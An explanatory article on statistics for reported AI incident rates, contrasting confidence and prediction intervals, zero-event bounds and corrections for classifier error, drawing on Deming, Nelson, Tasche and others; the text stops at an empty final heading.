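# Confidence intervals and prediction intervals for reported AI incident rates

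## What a reported incident rate can be an estimate of

An AI incident rate is the share of an AI system's uses that contain a defined harmful output or safety failure. A use can be a conversation, a single response or one run of an AI agent. Because incidents are rare, it is convenient to report them per 100,000 uses. Developers usually calculate the rate from a sample, so it is uncertain, and statisticians express that uncertainty as an interval between two numbers computed from the data. A confidence interval gives a range for the fixed probability that a use contains an incident, while a prediction interval gives a range for the rate or count in a further set of uses. The two intervals can differ greatly in width, even for the same reported rate.

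Suppose people have ten million conversations with a company's chatbot in one week. The company selects 100,000 of them at random and uses a classifier, an automated system that is often itself a language model, to label each one as an incident or not. The classifier finds 50 incidents, and the company reports a rate of 50 per 100,000. The ten million conversations are the batch, meaning all the uses that the figure covers, and the 100,000 are the sample. Classifier mistakes add their own uncertainty, but suppose for now that every label is right.

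Even then it is unclear what the 50 per 100,000 describes. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming raised the same difficulty about a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". He asked whether that meant half wool on average over this blanket or over a month's production, how many cuts of the cloth to test, and how much they might vary. The chatbot figure has at least four possible meanings.

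### Four targets

The most literal quantity a reported rate can estimate is the realised rate of the past week. A fixed number of the ten million conversations, probably near 5,000, contained an incident. The company could find that number by running the classifier over the remaining 9.9 million.

The underlying rate is the fixed probability that a conversation produces an incident. The week's conversations are one outcome of that probability, just as a run of tosses is one outcome of a coin's bias, and no finite run is enough to determine the bias exactly. If the company checked all ten million conversations and found 5,000 incidents, it would know the week's realised rate without error, but underlying rates from about 48.6 to 51.4 per 100,000 would still be compatible with that count at the usual 95% level.

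Realised figures can therefore change even when the underlying rate does not. Deming gave an example from road safety in *The Logic of Evaluation* (1975). A governor put 200 more policemen on the highways, and serious accidents fell from 74 to 63 in the following month. If accidents happen independently of one another, monthly counts vary by chance, and a drop of 11 is slightly less than one standard deviation of the difference between two such months. Fewer accidents did occur, but the drop is poor evidence that the roads had become safer.

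Many readers of an incident rate care about a third quantity, the realised rate in a future batch of conversations. A customer about to deploy the chatbot wants to know how many incidents its own users will meet, and a regulator may want to know what to expect in next month's report. If the underlying rate stays the same, the future batch will differ from the past one only by chance, but the difference can be large when the batch is small. For example, a customer with 2,000 conversations should expect one incident on average but has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none.

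The underlying rate may also have changed by then, for example because the company updated the model or new users arrived with different requests. Most deployed systems are in this situation, so the target is usually the realised rate of a future batch whose underlying rate is itself uncertain.

### Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals

*Statistical Intervals* (Meeker, Hahn and Escobar, 2017), the standard reference on the subject, defines a confidence interval by what would happen under repeated sampling. If we drew many independent random samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each by the same method, 95% of those intervals would, in the long run, contain the actual value of the parameter, which here is the underlying rate. The 95% describes the method. Any one interval either contains the underlying rate or misses it, and the interval itself doesn't show which.

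For the running example, a 95% confidence interval is about 38 to 66 per 100,000, calculated with the Wilson method. The tutorial *Teaching* (Hartnack and Roos, 2021) recommends this method for yes-or-no data. The choice of method matters because *Statistical Intervals Vive La Différence!* (Meeker, 2017) calls the common textbook formulas for such data seriously flawed.

A prediction interval has a parallel guarantee with a different object. Each repetition now has two parts: draw a sample and compute the interval, then draw the future batch and check whether its result falls inside. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, write the requirement as

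Pr[Y ∈ PI(X)] = 1 − α,

where X is the sample, Y the future result, PI(X) the interval computed from the sample, and α the accepted rate of failure, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The equation has to hold whatever the unknown underlying rate happens to be. They call a method exact if it meets the requirement with equality, and conservative if the probability is at least 1 − α.

Tian and colleagues trace the prediction of yes-or-no counts to a 1774 memoir by Laplace. The first use of "prediction interval" they find is from 1953, when the statistician Frank Proschan proposed the term because "confidence interval" generally referred to population parameters. Usage stayed inconsistent for some time, and a 1964 paper on predicting yes-or-no counts still used the phrase "confidence limit for the prediction".

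A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain what they are meant to contain. Meeker and colleagues define it formally in an appendix, *Generic Definition of Statistical Intervals and Formulas for Computing Coverage Probabilities*, and one use they list is checking whether an approximate method is good enough. To illustrate coverage by simulation, Hartnack and Roos drew 100 samples of 20 observations each, with a true probability of one half, and computed a 95% confidence interval from every sample. Seven of the 100 intervals missed the true probability, compared with an expected long-run average of about five. They then used samples of the same size to predict the number of events in 50 further observations, and eight of the 100 prediction intervals missed.

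*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of coverage for prediction intervals. Conditional coverage is the probability that the future result falls inside the interval, given the data already collected. It varies from sample to sample. If a sample happens to contain too few incidents, the interval will be too low, and the next batch will fall outside it more often than the nominal 5% of the time. Unconditional coverage averages over all the samples that could have been drawn. The nominal 95% refers to this average, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage for any particular interval.

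A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain at least a stated proportion of a population, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence.

### The common misreading

A 95% confidence interval for an incident rate is too narrow to serve as a 95% range for next week's figure, even if nothing about the chatbot or its users changes. The interval allows for chance variation in the first sample, but next week's figure will also vary by chance. Suppose a report gives "50 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 38 to 66)" and the underlying rate is really 60 per 100,000, which is inside the interval. About one in five new samples of 100,000 conversations would then contain more than 66 incidents. Averaged over all the first samples that might have occurred, a 95% confidence interval contains the result of a second sample of the same size only about 83% of the time.

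Contini, Spence and Stanley, in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, warn against assuming that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of capturing a later sample result. They cite simulations in which such intervals typically captured later results much less than 95% of the time. The shortfall varied greatly between research settings, so a reader cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from 95%.

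Training explains part of the problem. Meeker observed that textbooks seldom cover prediction intervals outside regression and time series, so people often calculate confidence intervals when they need prediction intervals. Hartnack and Roos found that the reporting guidelines they examined for medical and animal research suggest confidence intervals but do not mention prediction intervals. Specialists also confuse the two. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, pointed out that a paper on estimating how common a category is from a classifier's output had described its prediction intervals as confidence intervals.

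After a simulation study of the same problem, Tasche concluded that building prediction intervals instead of confidence intervals appeared to be unnecessary, but that conclusion does not carry over to forecasts of incident rates. His prediction intervals were for the share of positive cases in the sample the classifier had already processed, not in a future batch. His positive cases were also far more common than AI incidents, making up 5 or 20% of samples of 50 or 500 items.

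### Deming's distinction

Even with the right interval, the data may not bear on the target at all. Deming's 1975 paper is mostly about this problem. He divided statistical studies by the action that follows from them. In an enumerative study, someone will act on the material studied, as when a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for that shipload. In an analytic study, someone will act on the process that produced the material, with future output in mind. For example, a farmer compares two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next, and has no further interest in the plots already harvested.

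He tells them apart by imagining a 100% sample. A complete count would answer an enumerative question, within the limits of the measurement method, but it would not settle an analytic one, because even a full record of last week's product is inconclusive about future product. The test classifies the four targets as follows.

| Target | Does a complete, correct count of the past week settle it? | What an interval for it assumes |
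|---|---|---|
| Realised rate of the past week | Yes | The company drew its sample at random from the week |
| Underlying rate | No, though it narrows the range | Conversations are independent and share one probability of an incident |
| Realised rate of a future batch, same underlying rate | No | As for the underlying rate, and the probability stays the same |
| Realised rate of a future batch, underlying rate may have moved | No | Some account of how far the probability moves |

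The underlying rate is the hardest to fit into this scheme. When the sample is one conversation in a hundred, the interval for the underlying rate is almost identical to the interval for the past week's realised rate. As the sample grows, the interval for the past week becomes the narrower of the two, and at a full count its width is zero. Deming would probably have objected to the concept of an underlying rate. He wanted teachers to drop the terms "population" and "true value", and he held that nothing people measure has a true value apart from an agreed way of measuring it. An underlying rate is best understood as part of a model of the chatbot's behaviour, useful for as long as the conditions behind it hold.

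Deming concluded that the risk of making a wrong decision in an analytic problem is impossible to compute, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions and no statistical method extrapolates beyond the range of conditions studied. For example, a large airline wrote to him that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and Deming asked how past tests could cover all the conditions to come. Provost (2011), writing about studies of improvement in health care, pointed out that most statistical methods assume a random sample from the population of interest, and no one can draw a random sample from a future population. The company's 100,000 conversations are a random sample of last week's conversations, so they are at best a convenient stand-in for a sample of next week's.

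Applied strictly, this would rule out prediction intervals for incident rates, but Deming allowed "weak conditional formulas" in analytic problems. A prediction interval is such a formula because it gives a calculated probability on the condition that past and future results come from the same population. Contini and colleagues state that condition as a limitation of the method. Whether it holds depends on the chatbot and cannot be determined from the sample. Deming described a railway that had weighed its loads of iron ore pellets for two years and found little correlation between the length of a train and the average weight per car. The finding was useful because the engineers and accountants knew the railway well enough to be confident that the next year would be much the same.

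A developer with many weeks of records is in a somewhat better position than Deming's argument suggests, because it can measure how much the rate has varied, but it must still assume that future changes will resemble past ones. After the airline's letter, Deming resolved to make subject-matter experts specify in advance the range of conditions a test would cover and explain that the results held only within that range. For the chatbot, such a statement would list the model version, the safeguards in force, and the kinds of users and requests in the sample.

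## How the size of the next batch separates the two intervals

Suppose that every week, each conversation has the same probability p of containing an incident, conversations are independent of one another, and every label is correct. These assumptions don't hold exactly for deployed chatbots, because rates drift and classifiers make mistakes, but they isolate how much of the gap between the two intervals comes from batch size alone.

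### Three error variances

Let n be the number of conversations in the sample and p̂ the reported rate, so that n = 100,000 and p̂ = 0.0005 in the running example. Score each conversation 1 if it contains an incident and 0 if it does not. One score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has that variance divided by n. As an estimate of the underlying rate, p̂ therefore has the error variance

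p(1 − p)/n.

Its square root, the standard error, is about 7.1 per 100,000 if we put 0.0005 in place of the unknown p.

Now take a future batch of m conversations. Its realised rate also scatters around p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. The gap between the reported rate and the future rate contains both errors, and because the two sets of conversations are independent, the variances add. Contini and colleagues work through the same sum for a laboratory that has tested the blood of 100 people and plans to test 200 more. The variance between people is 225, so the average of the 100 has variance 2.25, the average of the 200 has variance 1.125, and the difference between the averages has variance 3.375. For incident rates the sum is

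p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m).

The realised rate of the past week takes one more step. Of the week's N conversations, the company has already checked n, so only the other N − n are unknown. Estimating the week's rate is thus a prediction problem for a batch of N − n conversations, except that an error about them affects only their share of the total, (N − n)/N. Multiplying the prediction variance by the square of that share gives

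((N − n)/N)² × p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/(N − n)) = p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N).

Royall also treats estimating a total as predicting the units outside the sample. In an example about hospitals of different sizes, Royall's error variance reduces to this formula when all the hospitals are the same size. Krishnamoorthy and Lv (2020), in *Prediction intervals for hypergeometric distributions*, use the more familiar "finite population correction", which multiplies the ordinary variance by (N − n)/(N − 1). The N − 1 appears because they start from the actual share of defective items in a finite lot instead of an underlying probability.

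When N is ten million, the correction lowers the standard error from 7.07 to 7.03 per 100,000. If the company had checked half of the week's conversations, the correction would have halved the variance.

### The width ratio

A confidence interval for the underlying rate has a width proportional to √(1/n), and a prediction interval for a future batch has a width proportional to √(1/n + 1/m). Dividing one by the other gives the ratio

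√(1 + n/m).

The underlying rate cancels out, so the ratio is the same for common and rare incidents as long as the normal approximation holds. The ratio is close to 1 when the future batch is much larger than the sample, and it grows without limit as the batch shrinks relative to the sample.

For the running example, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval is about 37 to 66 per 100,000. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count of 50 or more would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the value at which a count of 50 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Hartnack and Roos advise against this method, but with 50 incidents its limits differ from the Wilson limits by less than 1 per 100,000. The table compares this sample with future batches of five sizes, using prediction intervals from the beta-binomial method explained below.

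| Size of the future batch (m) | Width ratio √(1 + n/m) | 95% prediction interval, incidents | The same, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.05 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 200 |
| 10,000 | 3.32 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 100,000 | 1.41 | 32 to 72 | 32 to 72 |
| 1 million | 1.05 | about 370 to 660 | 37 to 66 |
| 100 million | 1.00 | about 37,500 to 65,400 | 38 to 65 |

The ratio is only a rough guide for the smallest batches. For 1,000 conversations, the normal approximation gives a range from −89 to 189 per 100,000, but a rate cannot be negative. Counts make more sense at this size, and a customer with 1,000 conversations should expect zero, one or two incidents.

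More data would not help that customer. Even if the developer knew the underlying rate to be exactly 50 per 100,000, the 95% ranges would still be 0 to 2 incidents in 1,000 conversations and 1 to 10 in 10,000, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from chance scatter in the future batch. In a batch of 100 million conversations, however, chance scatter almost averages out, so nearly all the uncertainty is about p, and a sample four times as large would halve the width of the interval.

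Large deployments therefore need an interval even though their realised rates are stable. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts safety failures by multiplying the expected number of queries by the estimated failure probability. In the running example, this gives 50,000 incidents in 100 million conversations. That is a good central forecast, but the prediction interval around it is about 28,000 incidents wide.

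The right m depends on which figure someone wants to predict. Suppose the company will again check a random 100,000 of next week's ten million conversations. For predicting the rate it will publish, m = 100,000 and the width ratio is 1.41. For predicting the actual rate across all ten million, m = 10 million and the ratio is 1.005. A regulator checking whether the next report is out of line needs the wider interval, while one estimating how many users will encounter an incident can use the narrower one.

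### Why 95% becomes 83%

Because of the √2 in the equal-sized case, a 95% confidence interval also contains the next sample's rate only about 83% of the time. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p̂, but the difference between p̂ and the next rate has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The interval therefore extends only 1.96/√2 ≈ 1.386 of those standard deviations on each side, and a normally distributed quantity falls within that distance of its mean 83.4% of the time.

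That figure is an average over first samples. Cumming and Maillardet (2006) calculated how the capture rate varies between first samples, and *Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) gives the median as 89.6%, well above the mean. If the first sample matches the underlying rate exactly, its interval captures 95% of later results. If it misses by one standard error, the interval captures 83%, and if it misses by 1.96 standard errors, the interval captures 50%. Most intervals therefore have fairly high capture rates, but a few have very low ones.

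Cumming, Williams and Fidler surveyed researchers who had published in leading journals of psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine. They showed them one average with its 95% interval and asked them to mark where ten repeat averages might fall. Most appeared to believe, wrongly, that the interval would capture about 95% of repeat averages. Error bars of one standard error, another common way to show uncertainty, capture only 52% of them.

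When the batches differ in size, the capture rate can be far lower than 83%. In a batch of 10,000 conversations, only counts of 4, 5 and 6 incidents give a rate inside the confidence interval of 37 to 66 per 100,000, and the chance of getting one of those counts is about 48%. In a batch of 1,000, the possible rates are 0, 100, 200 and so on per 100,000, so none of them can fall inside the interval. A customer that saw one incident in 1,000 conversations might compare its rate of 100 per 100,000 with the published interval and conclude that its deployment was unusually dangerous, even though the result was ordinary.

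### Prediction intervals from counts

The most widely used formula for predicting a yes-or-no count comes from a 1982 book by the statistician Wayne Nelson. Wang, in *Closed Form Prediction Intervals Applied for Disease Counts*, sets it out as follows. First multiply the observed rate by the size of the future batch to get the expected count, mp̂. Then go up and down from there by

z √(mp̂(1 − p̂)(m + n)/n),

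where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Dividing everything by m recovers the variance p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m), with p̂ in place of p. For a second sample of 100,000 the formula gives 50 ± 19.6, or about 30 to 70 incidents.

The formula's weakness is that it uses p̂ inside the square root. If a sample happens to contain too few incidents, the interval is both too low and too narrow, and if it contains none, the interval has zero width. Wang computed the formula's exact coverage for future batches of 50 and found that it falls far below the nominal level as the underlying probability approaches zero, where AI incident rates lie.

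To correct this, Wang estimates the variance from the past and future counts together, roughly (x + Y)/(n + m), where x is the observed count and Y the unknown future one. He then solves for the values of Y that lie just within 1.96 standard deviations. For the running example, this "score" interval is 32 to 72. It is slightly higher than Nelson's because a high future count would be evidence that the underlying rate is higher than 50 per 100,000.

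Wang tried both methods on hearing tests of newborns in Rhode Island. In 1993 and 1994, 23 of 23,061 newborns had permanent hearing loss, or about 100 per 100,000, so the data are about as sparse as AI incident data. From these two years, Nelson's formula gave a 90% prediction interval of 13.1 to 36.7 cases for 1995 and 1996, and the score method gave 14.3 to 38.4. The actual number was 38, just outside Nelson's interval and just inside the score interval. This single comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods, and the rate may also have risen between the two periods. Wang's coverage calculations are better evidence for the score interval.

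R Documentation's *predIntPois*, the manual page for a statistical function, describes another method, which Nelson published in 1970 for counts of rare events and which removes the unknown rate altogether. If two samples are equally large and the rate is constant, each incident is equally likely to fall in either sample, whatever the rate. A possible future count therefore stays in the interval unless the split between it and the 50 incidents already seen is too lopsided for a fair coin. A future count of 72 makes 122 incidents in all, and 122 tosses give 72 or more heads nearly 3% of the time, so 72 stays in the interval. The chance of 73 or more heads in 123 tosses is just under the 2.5% cutoff, so 73 is excluded. The lower limit is 32. When the samples differ in size, the coin is biased, with probability m/(n + m) that an incident falls in the future batch.

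The beta-binomial method, which Hartnack and Roos recommend, is Bayesian. It treats the underlying rate as uncertain and describes that uncertainty with a probability distribution, in four steps:

1. Choose a prior distribution for p, which represents what was known before the sample. The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, and it carries about as much weight as one observation.
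2. Add the data. After x incidents in n conversations, the distribution for p is a beta distribution with parameters x + 0.5 and n − x + 0.5, here 50.5 and 99,950.5.
3. For every possible value of p, calculate the binomial probabilities of the future counts, and average them using the distribution from step 2 as weights. The result is the beta-binomial predictive distribution.
4. Cut off 2.5% of the probability at each end.

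In formula form, the probability of Y = y incidents in the future batch is

C(m, y) × B(x + y + 0.5, n + m − x − y + 0.5) / B(x + 0.5, n − x + 0.5),

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to choose y conversations out of m, and B is the beta function. A short simulation does the same job: draw a value of p from the beta distribution, draw a count from the binomial distribution with that p, repeat many thousands of times, and read off the percentiles. Hartnack and Roos apply the method to a laboratory experiment in which 2 of 16 simulated horse kicks broke a bone. It predicts between 0 and 19 fractures in 50 further kicks, and between 2 and 36 in 100.

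They recommend the Bayesian route partly because, to their knowledge, no simple classical method performs well for a single sample of yes-or-no data. That seems too harsh, since the score interval, the coin-tossing method and the beta-binomial distribution all give 32 to 72 in the running example. An exact classical method has also existed since 1964, although Krishnamoorthy and Lv describe it as too conservative and awkward to compute. The beta-binomial method has the practical advantage of giving a probability for every possible count, including zero. However, its 95% is a probability given the prior and may not equal the coverage over repeated samples.

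### When the sample contains no incidents

The choice of method matters most when the count is zero. Suppose the company checks 100,000 conversations and finds no incidents. The underlying rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no incidents in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Here, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the underlying rate is 3 per 100,000. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 3.7 per 100,000.

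Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and considered it usable for samples larger than 30. The same calculation appears in work on language models. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases for a system that turns plain-language descriptions into a formal engineering language. The 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is about 0.5%, and holds only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

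Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe the rule of three as a worst case and propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate. Here the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per 100,000 and the best estimate is 0.4 per 100,000, so the developer should not expect 3 incidents in the next 100,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no incidents in a second sample of the same size is only 5% if the rate is 3 per 100,000, but 67% if it is 0.4 per 100,000.

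A predictive distribution averages over the possible rates instead of picking one. After a clean sample of n, the chance that the next m conversations are also clean is close to

(n/(n + m))ᵃ,

where a is the first parameter of the beta prior. A uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally likely beforehand, has a = 1, so the chance of a second clean sample of the same size is 50%. With the Jeffreys prior a is 0.5, and the chance is √0.5, or 71%. The 95% upper limits on the next count differ as well: 4 incidents under the uniform prior and 2 under Jeffreys. With 50 incidents in the sample the same change of prior would shift the predicted count by half an incident.

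*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the 50% figure for safety-critical software. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a program run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. For that observer's median estimate of the time to failure to be a billion hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that one can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but hold that representing it differently would not close the gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what safety requires.

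Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that supposedly neutral priors disagree with one another, so none of them is neutral. They note that a uniform prior gives a 50% chance to values of p above one half, which is absurd for a rare side effect. They would use real background knowledge instead. In their example, an older contrast agent for medical imaging caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, lowers that limit to 0.11%. The argument is persuasive where a good comparison exists, but most of the reassurance then comes from the prior. A developer that based its prior on an earlier model's record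 would have to defend the comparison.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average of the distribution for that rate. The cautious bound therefore understated her chance of having the disorder. For this reason, they recommend reporting the whole distribution, so that readers can calculate whatever forecast they need.

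### The chance of at least one event

For a harm so grave that a single case is unacceptable, the useful forecast is the chance that it happens at all. If each use is free of the harm with probability 1 − p, then all m uses are free of it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, and the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

When p is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−mp), so it depends almost entirely on the product mp. A harm with a probability of one in ten million per conversation has a 1% chance of appearing in 100,000 conversations, a 63% chance in ten million, and a 99.995% chance in 100 million. A sample of 100,000 would therefore almost certainly miss a harm that is more likely than not to occur in the following week.

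Testing on the scale needed to rule this out is rarely feasible. To be 95% confident, using the rule of three, that the chance of any event in the next m uses is at most 5%, the developer needs about 58 × m tests without an event. For a week of ten million conversations, that is 580 million tests. The predictive formula requires fewer, about 19 × m under a uniform prior and 9 × m under Jeffreys, but even the Jeffreys figure amounts to more than nine weeks of complete records with no events.

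Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each test. Instead of recording whether one answer to a query was harmful, they estimate the probability that the query produces a harmful answer, which can be small but above zero even when every answer seen so far was safe. If query i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

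1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ),

and this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ when all the probabilities are equal. The simpler formula also holds on average for queries drawn independently from one population, with p as their mean probability. The difficulty lies in estimating that mean, because most of it may come from a few dangerous queries that a small test is unlikely to include.

Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They transform the probabilities so that, in the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given level falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. In tests with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

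That is much better than a count of zero, but it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. A tenfold error is also large for this purpose. If a developer estimates a 10% chance of at least one event and p is really ten times higher than estimated, the actual chance is 65%.

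## What changes when a classifier does the counting

The calculations so far have assumed that every label is right. A real classifier flags some harmless conversations and misses some incidents. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of incidents it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Many papers use specificity, 1 − f, instead of f. Because nearly all conversations are harmless, even a very low false-positive rate can badly distort the count.

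### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose the underlying rate is 50 per 100,000 and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 conversations, it flags on average 45 of the 50 incidents and 100 of the 99,950 harmless conversations. The flagged share is therefore about 145 per 100,000, almost three times the true rate. Its Wilson 95% interval is 123 to 171 per 100,000, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around 145 without bringing it closer to the true rate.

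If r is the flagged share and p the underlying rate, then on average

r = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives the corrected estimate

p̂ = (r − f)/(s − f).

The numerator subtracts the false positives, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for misses. Machine-learning researchers call this method "adjusted classify and count", and epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it under the latter name for language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.00145 − 0.001)/0.899, or 50 per 100,000.

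The developer doesn't know s and f exactly, and small errors in f change the estimate a lot. Using a false-positive rate of 0.12% instead of 0.1% lowers the corrected estimate by about 22, to 28 per 100,000, and using 0.15% makes it negative. Errors in s matter much less. Using a sensitivity of 95% instead of 90% lowers the estimate only to 47 per 100,000. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with false claims, which also make up a small fraction of what people post.

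Multiplying the flagged count by the classifier's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real incidents, works only if precision is measured where incidents are as common as in the data being counted. In the example, precision is 45 out of 145, or 31%. A validation set made up half of incidents and half of harmless conversations would put it at 99.9%, leaving the "corrected" count at 145. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show by simulation that methods of this kind become biased when the validation set has a different mix of classes from the data, while adjusted classify and count does not. Developers of incident classifiers usually need a validation set with a higher share of incidents than the data, because a random sample would contain very few.

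### Uncertainty from the validation set

Lee and colleagues also give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. If the validation set has v₀ harmless conversations and v₁ incidents, the variance is

Var(p̂) = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/v₀ + p² s(1 − s)/v₁] / (s − f)².

The terms inside the brackets are the chance scatter in the flagged share, the error in the false-positive rate, and the error in the sensitivity. A larger sample of conversations reduces only the first. When a developer runs its classifier over millions of conversations, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the validation set.

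When incidents are rare, the sensitivity term is tiny because it contains p². In the running example, with 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 incidents in the validation set, the standard error is 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 7.1 if the labels were perfect. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate accounts for 87% of the variance. The 95% confidence interval, cut off at zero, is 0 to 124 per 100,000. For a fixed labelling budget, the variance is smallest with about 210 labelled harmless conversations for every labelled incident.

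In his 2019 study of classifier-based estimates, Tasche measured how leaving validation error out of the interval affects coverage. He used test samples of 500 items, 20% of them positive, and a strong classifier. When five estimation methods used the exact error rates, their nominal 90% intervals contained the underlying rate in 86 to 92% of runs. When he estimated the error rates from 100 labelled items but treated those estimates as exact, coverage fell to between 64 and 75%.

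Bootstrapping restored coverage to between 91 and 95%. A bootstrap draws new sets of the same size, with replacement, from both the labelled and the unlabelled items, recomputes the corrected estimate, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. For the basic version of adjusted classify and count, bootstrapping widened the average interval from 8.1 to 15.1 percentage points.

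A bootstrap can still fail when the classifier rarely errs. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, a validation set of 1,000 harmless conversations has a 37% chance of producing no false positives. Every resample then also contains none, so the bootstrap treats the rate as exactly zero, and the corrected estimate is about 161 per 100,000. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles the equivalent problem for misses by drawing the error rates from beta distributions with a Jeffreys prior, which leaves some uncertainty even when the classifier makes no errors on a small set. The paper has 48 labelled items per condition and concludes that this is too few for a precise corrected figure.

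If human labels are needed anyway, people could label a random sample and skip the classifier. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches using the same number of human labels. In the running example, direct labelling is better because the corrected estimate has about 2.6 times the variance of the human count, even if the classifier processes unlimited conversations. The classifier would be better only if its false-positive rate were below about 0.036%.

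Another option is for people to check only the conversations the classifier flags. They would confirm about 45 of the 145, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 again gives 50. False positives no longer affect the estimate, and the standard error falls to about 7.6 per 100,000 if the developer has measured sensitivity on 100 incidents. A fair sample of incidents for that measurement is hard to find, because the incidents the classifier misses are among the conversations nobody has read.

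Sensitivity can also be much lower than 90%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of customer-transaction agents, and uses a figure of about 20% for the model's sensitivity. The model flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that this result puts no bound on the true defect rate without human labels. This is right if the model's sensitivity on those conversations is unknown. If it were reliably 20%, no flags in 100,000 conversations would still put the rate below about 15 per 100,000, by the rule of three.

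### Tasche's comparison of the two intervals

Tasche used simulation to test whether the distinction between confidence and prediction intervals still matters when classifier error is this large. Each item's score is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 for negative items and either 1 or 2.5 for positive items. A random positive item scores higher than a random negative one 96% of the time when the positive mean is 2.5 (a strong classifier) and 76% of the time when it is 1 (a weak one).

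For each setting he ran 100 simulations, each with a new unlabelled test sample of 50 or 500 items, and built 90% intervals with ten estimation methods. Three were versions of adjusted classify and count with different thresholds, and a fourth took the median of the corrected estimates over many thresholds. Two averaged the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels. Two sorted the scores into 4 or 8 bins and used the Hellinger distance to find the mixture of positive and negative items that best matched the binned scores. Of the last two, one used another distance measure and the other used maximum likelihood.

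To turn a confidence interval into a prediction interval, Tasche took each bootstrap estimate of the rate, drew a binomial count using that rate and the test sample's size, and divided the count by that size. He then checked how often each kind of interval contained the actual share of positives in the test sample. He made this comparison only with test samples of 50 items, because the actual share should differ most visibly from the underlying rate in a small sample. The labelled sets had 100 items.

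| Setting | Interval | Coverage, eight methods | Coverage, Hellinger with 4 and 8 bins | Average length, eight methods (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier; 33% positive in labelled set, 20% in test population | Confidence | 89–98% | 98%, 95% | 25–29 |
| | Prediction | 94–100% | 99%, 99% | 30–33 |
| Weak classifier; 67% and 20% | Confidence | 90–98% | 90%, 77% | 47–70 |
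| | Prediction | 91–99% | 92%, 87% | 47–73 |
| Weak classifier; 67% and 5% | Confidence | 89–98% | 83%, 62% | 33–58 |
| | Prediction | 92–98% | 90%, 75% | 35–63 |

Except with the Hellinger methods, the confidence intervals contained the realised share at least about as often as they should. The prediction intervals were longer and in many cases contained it more often than they should. Tasche concluded that test samples of about 50 or more need no special technique for prediction intervals, but he described his findings as suggestive and illustrative. When a reviewer asked for larger simulations, he replied that his scripts already took several hours to run, and he added a note to the paper that the study should ideally be extended.

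### The same sample and a future batch

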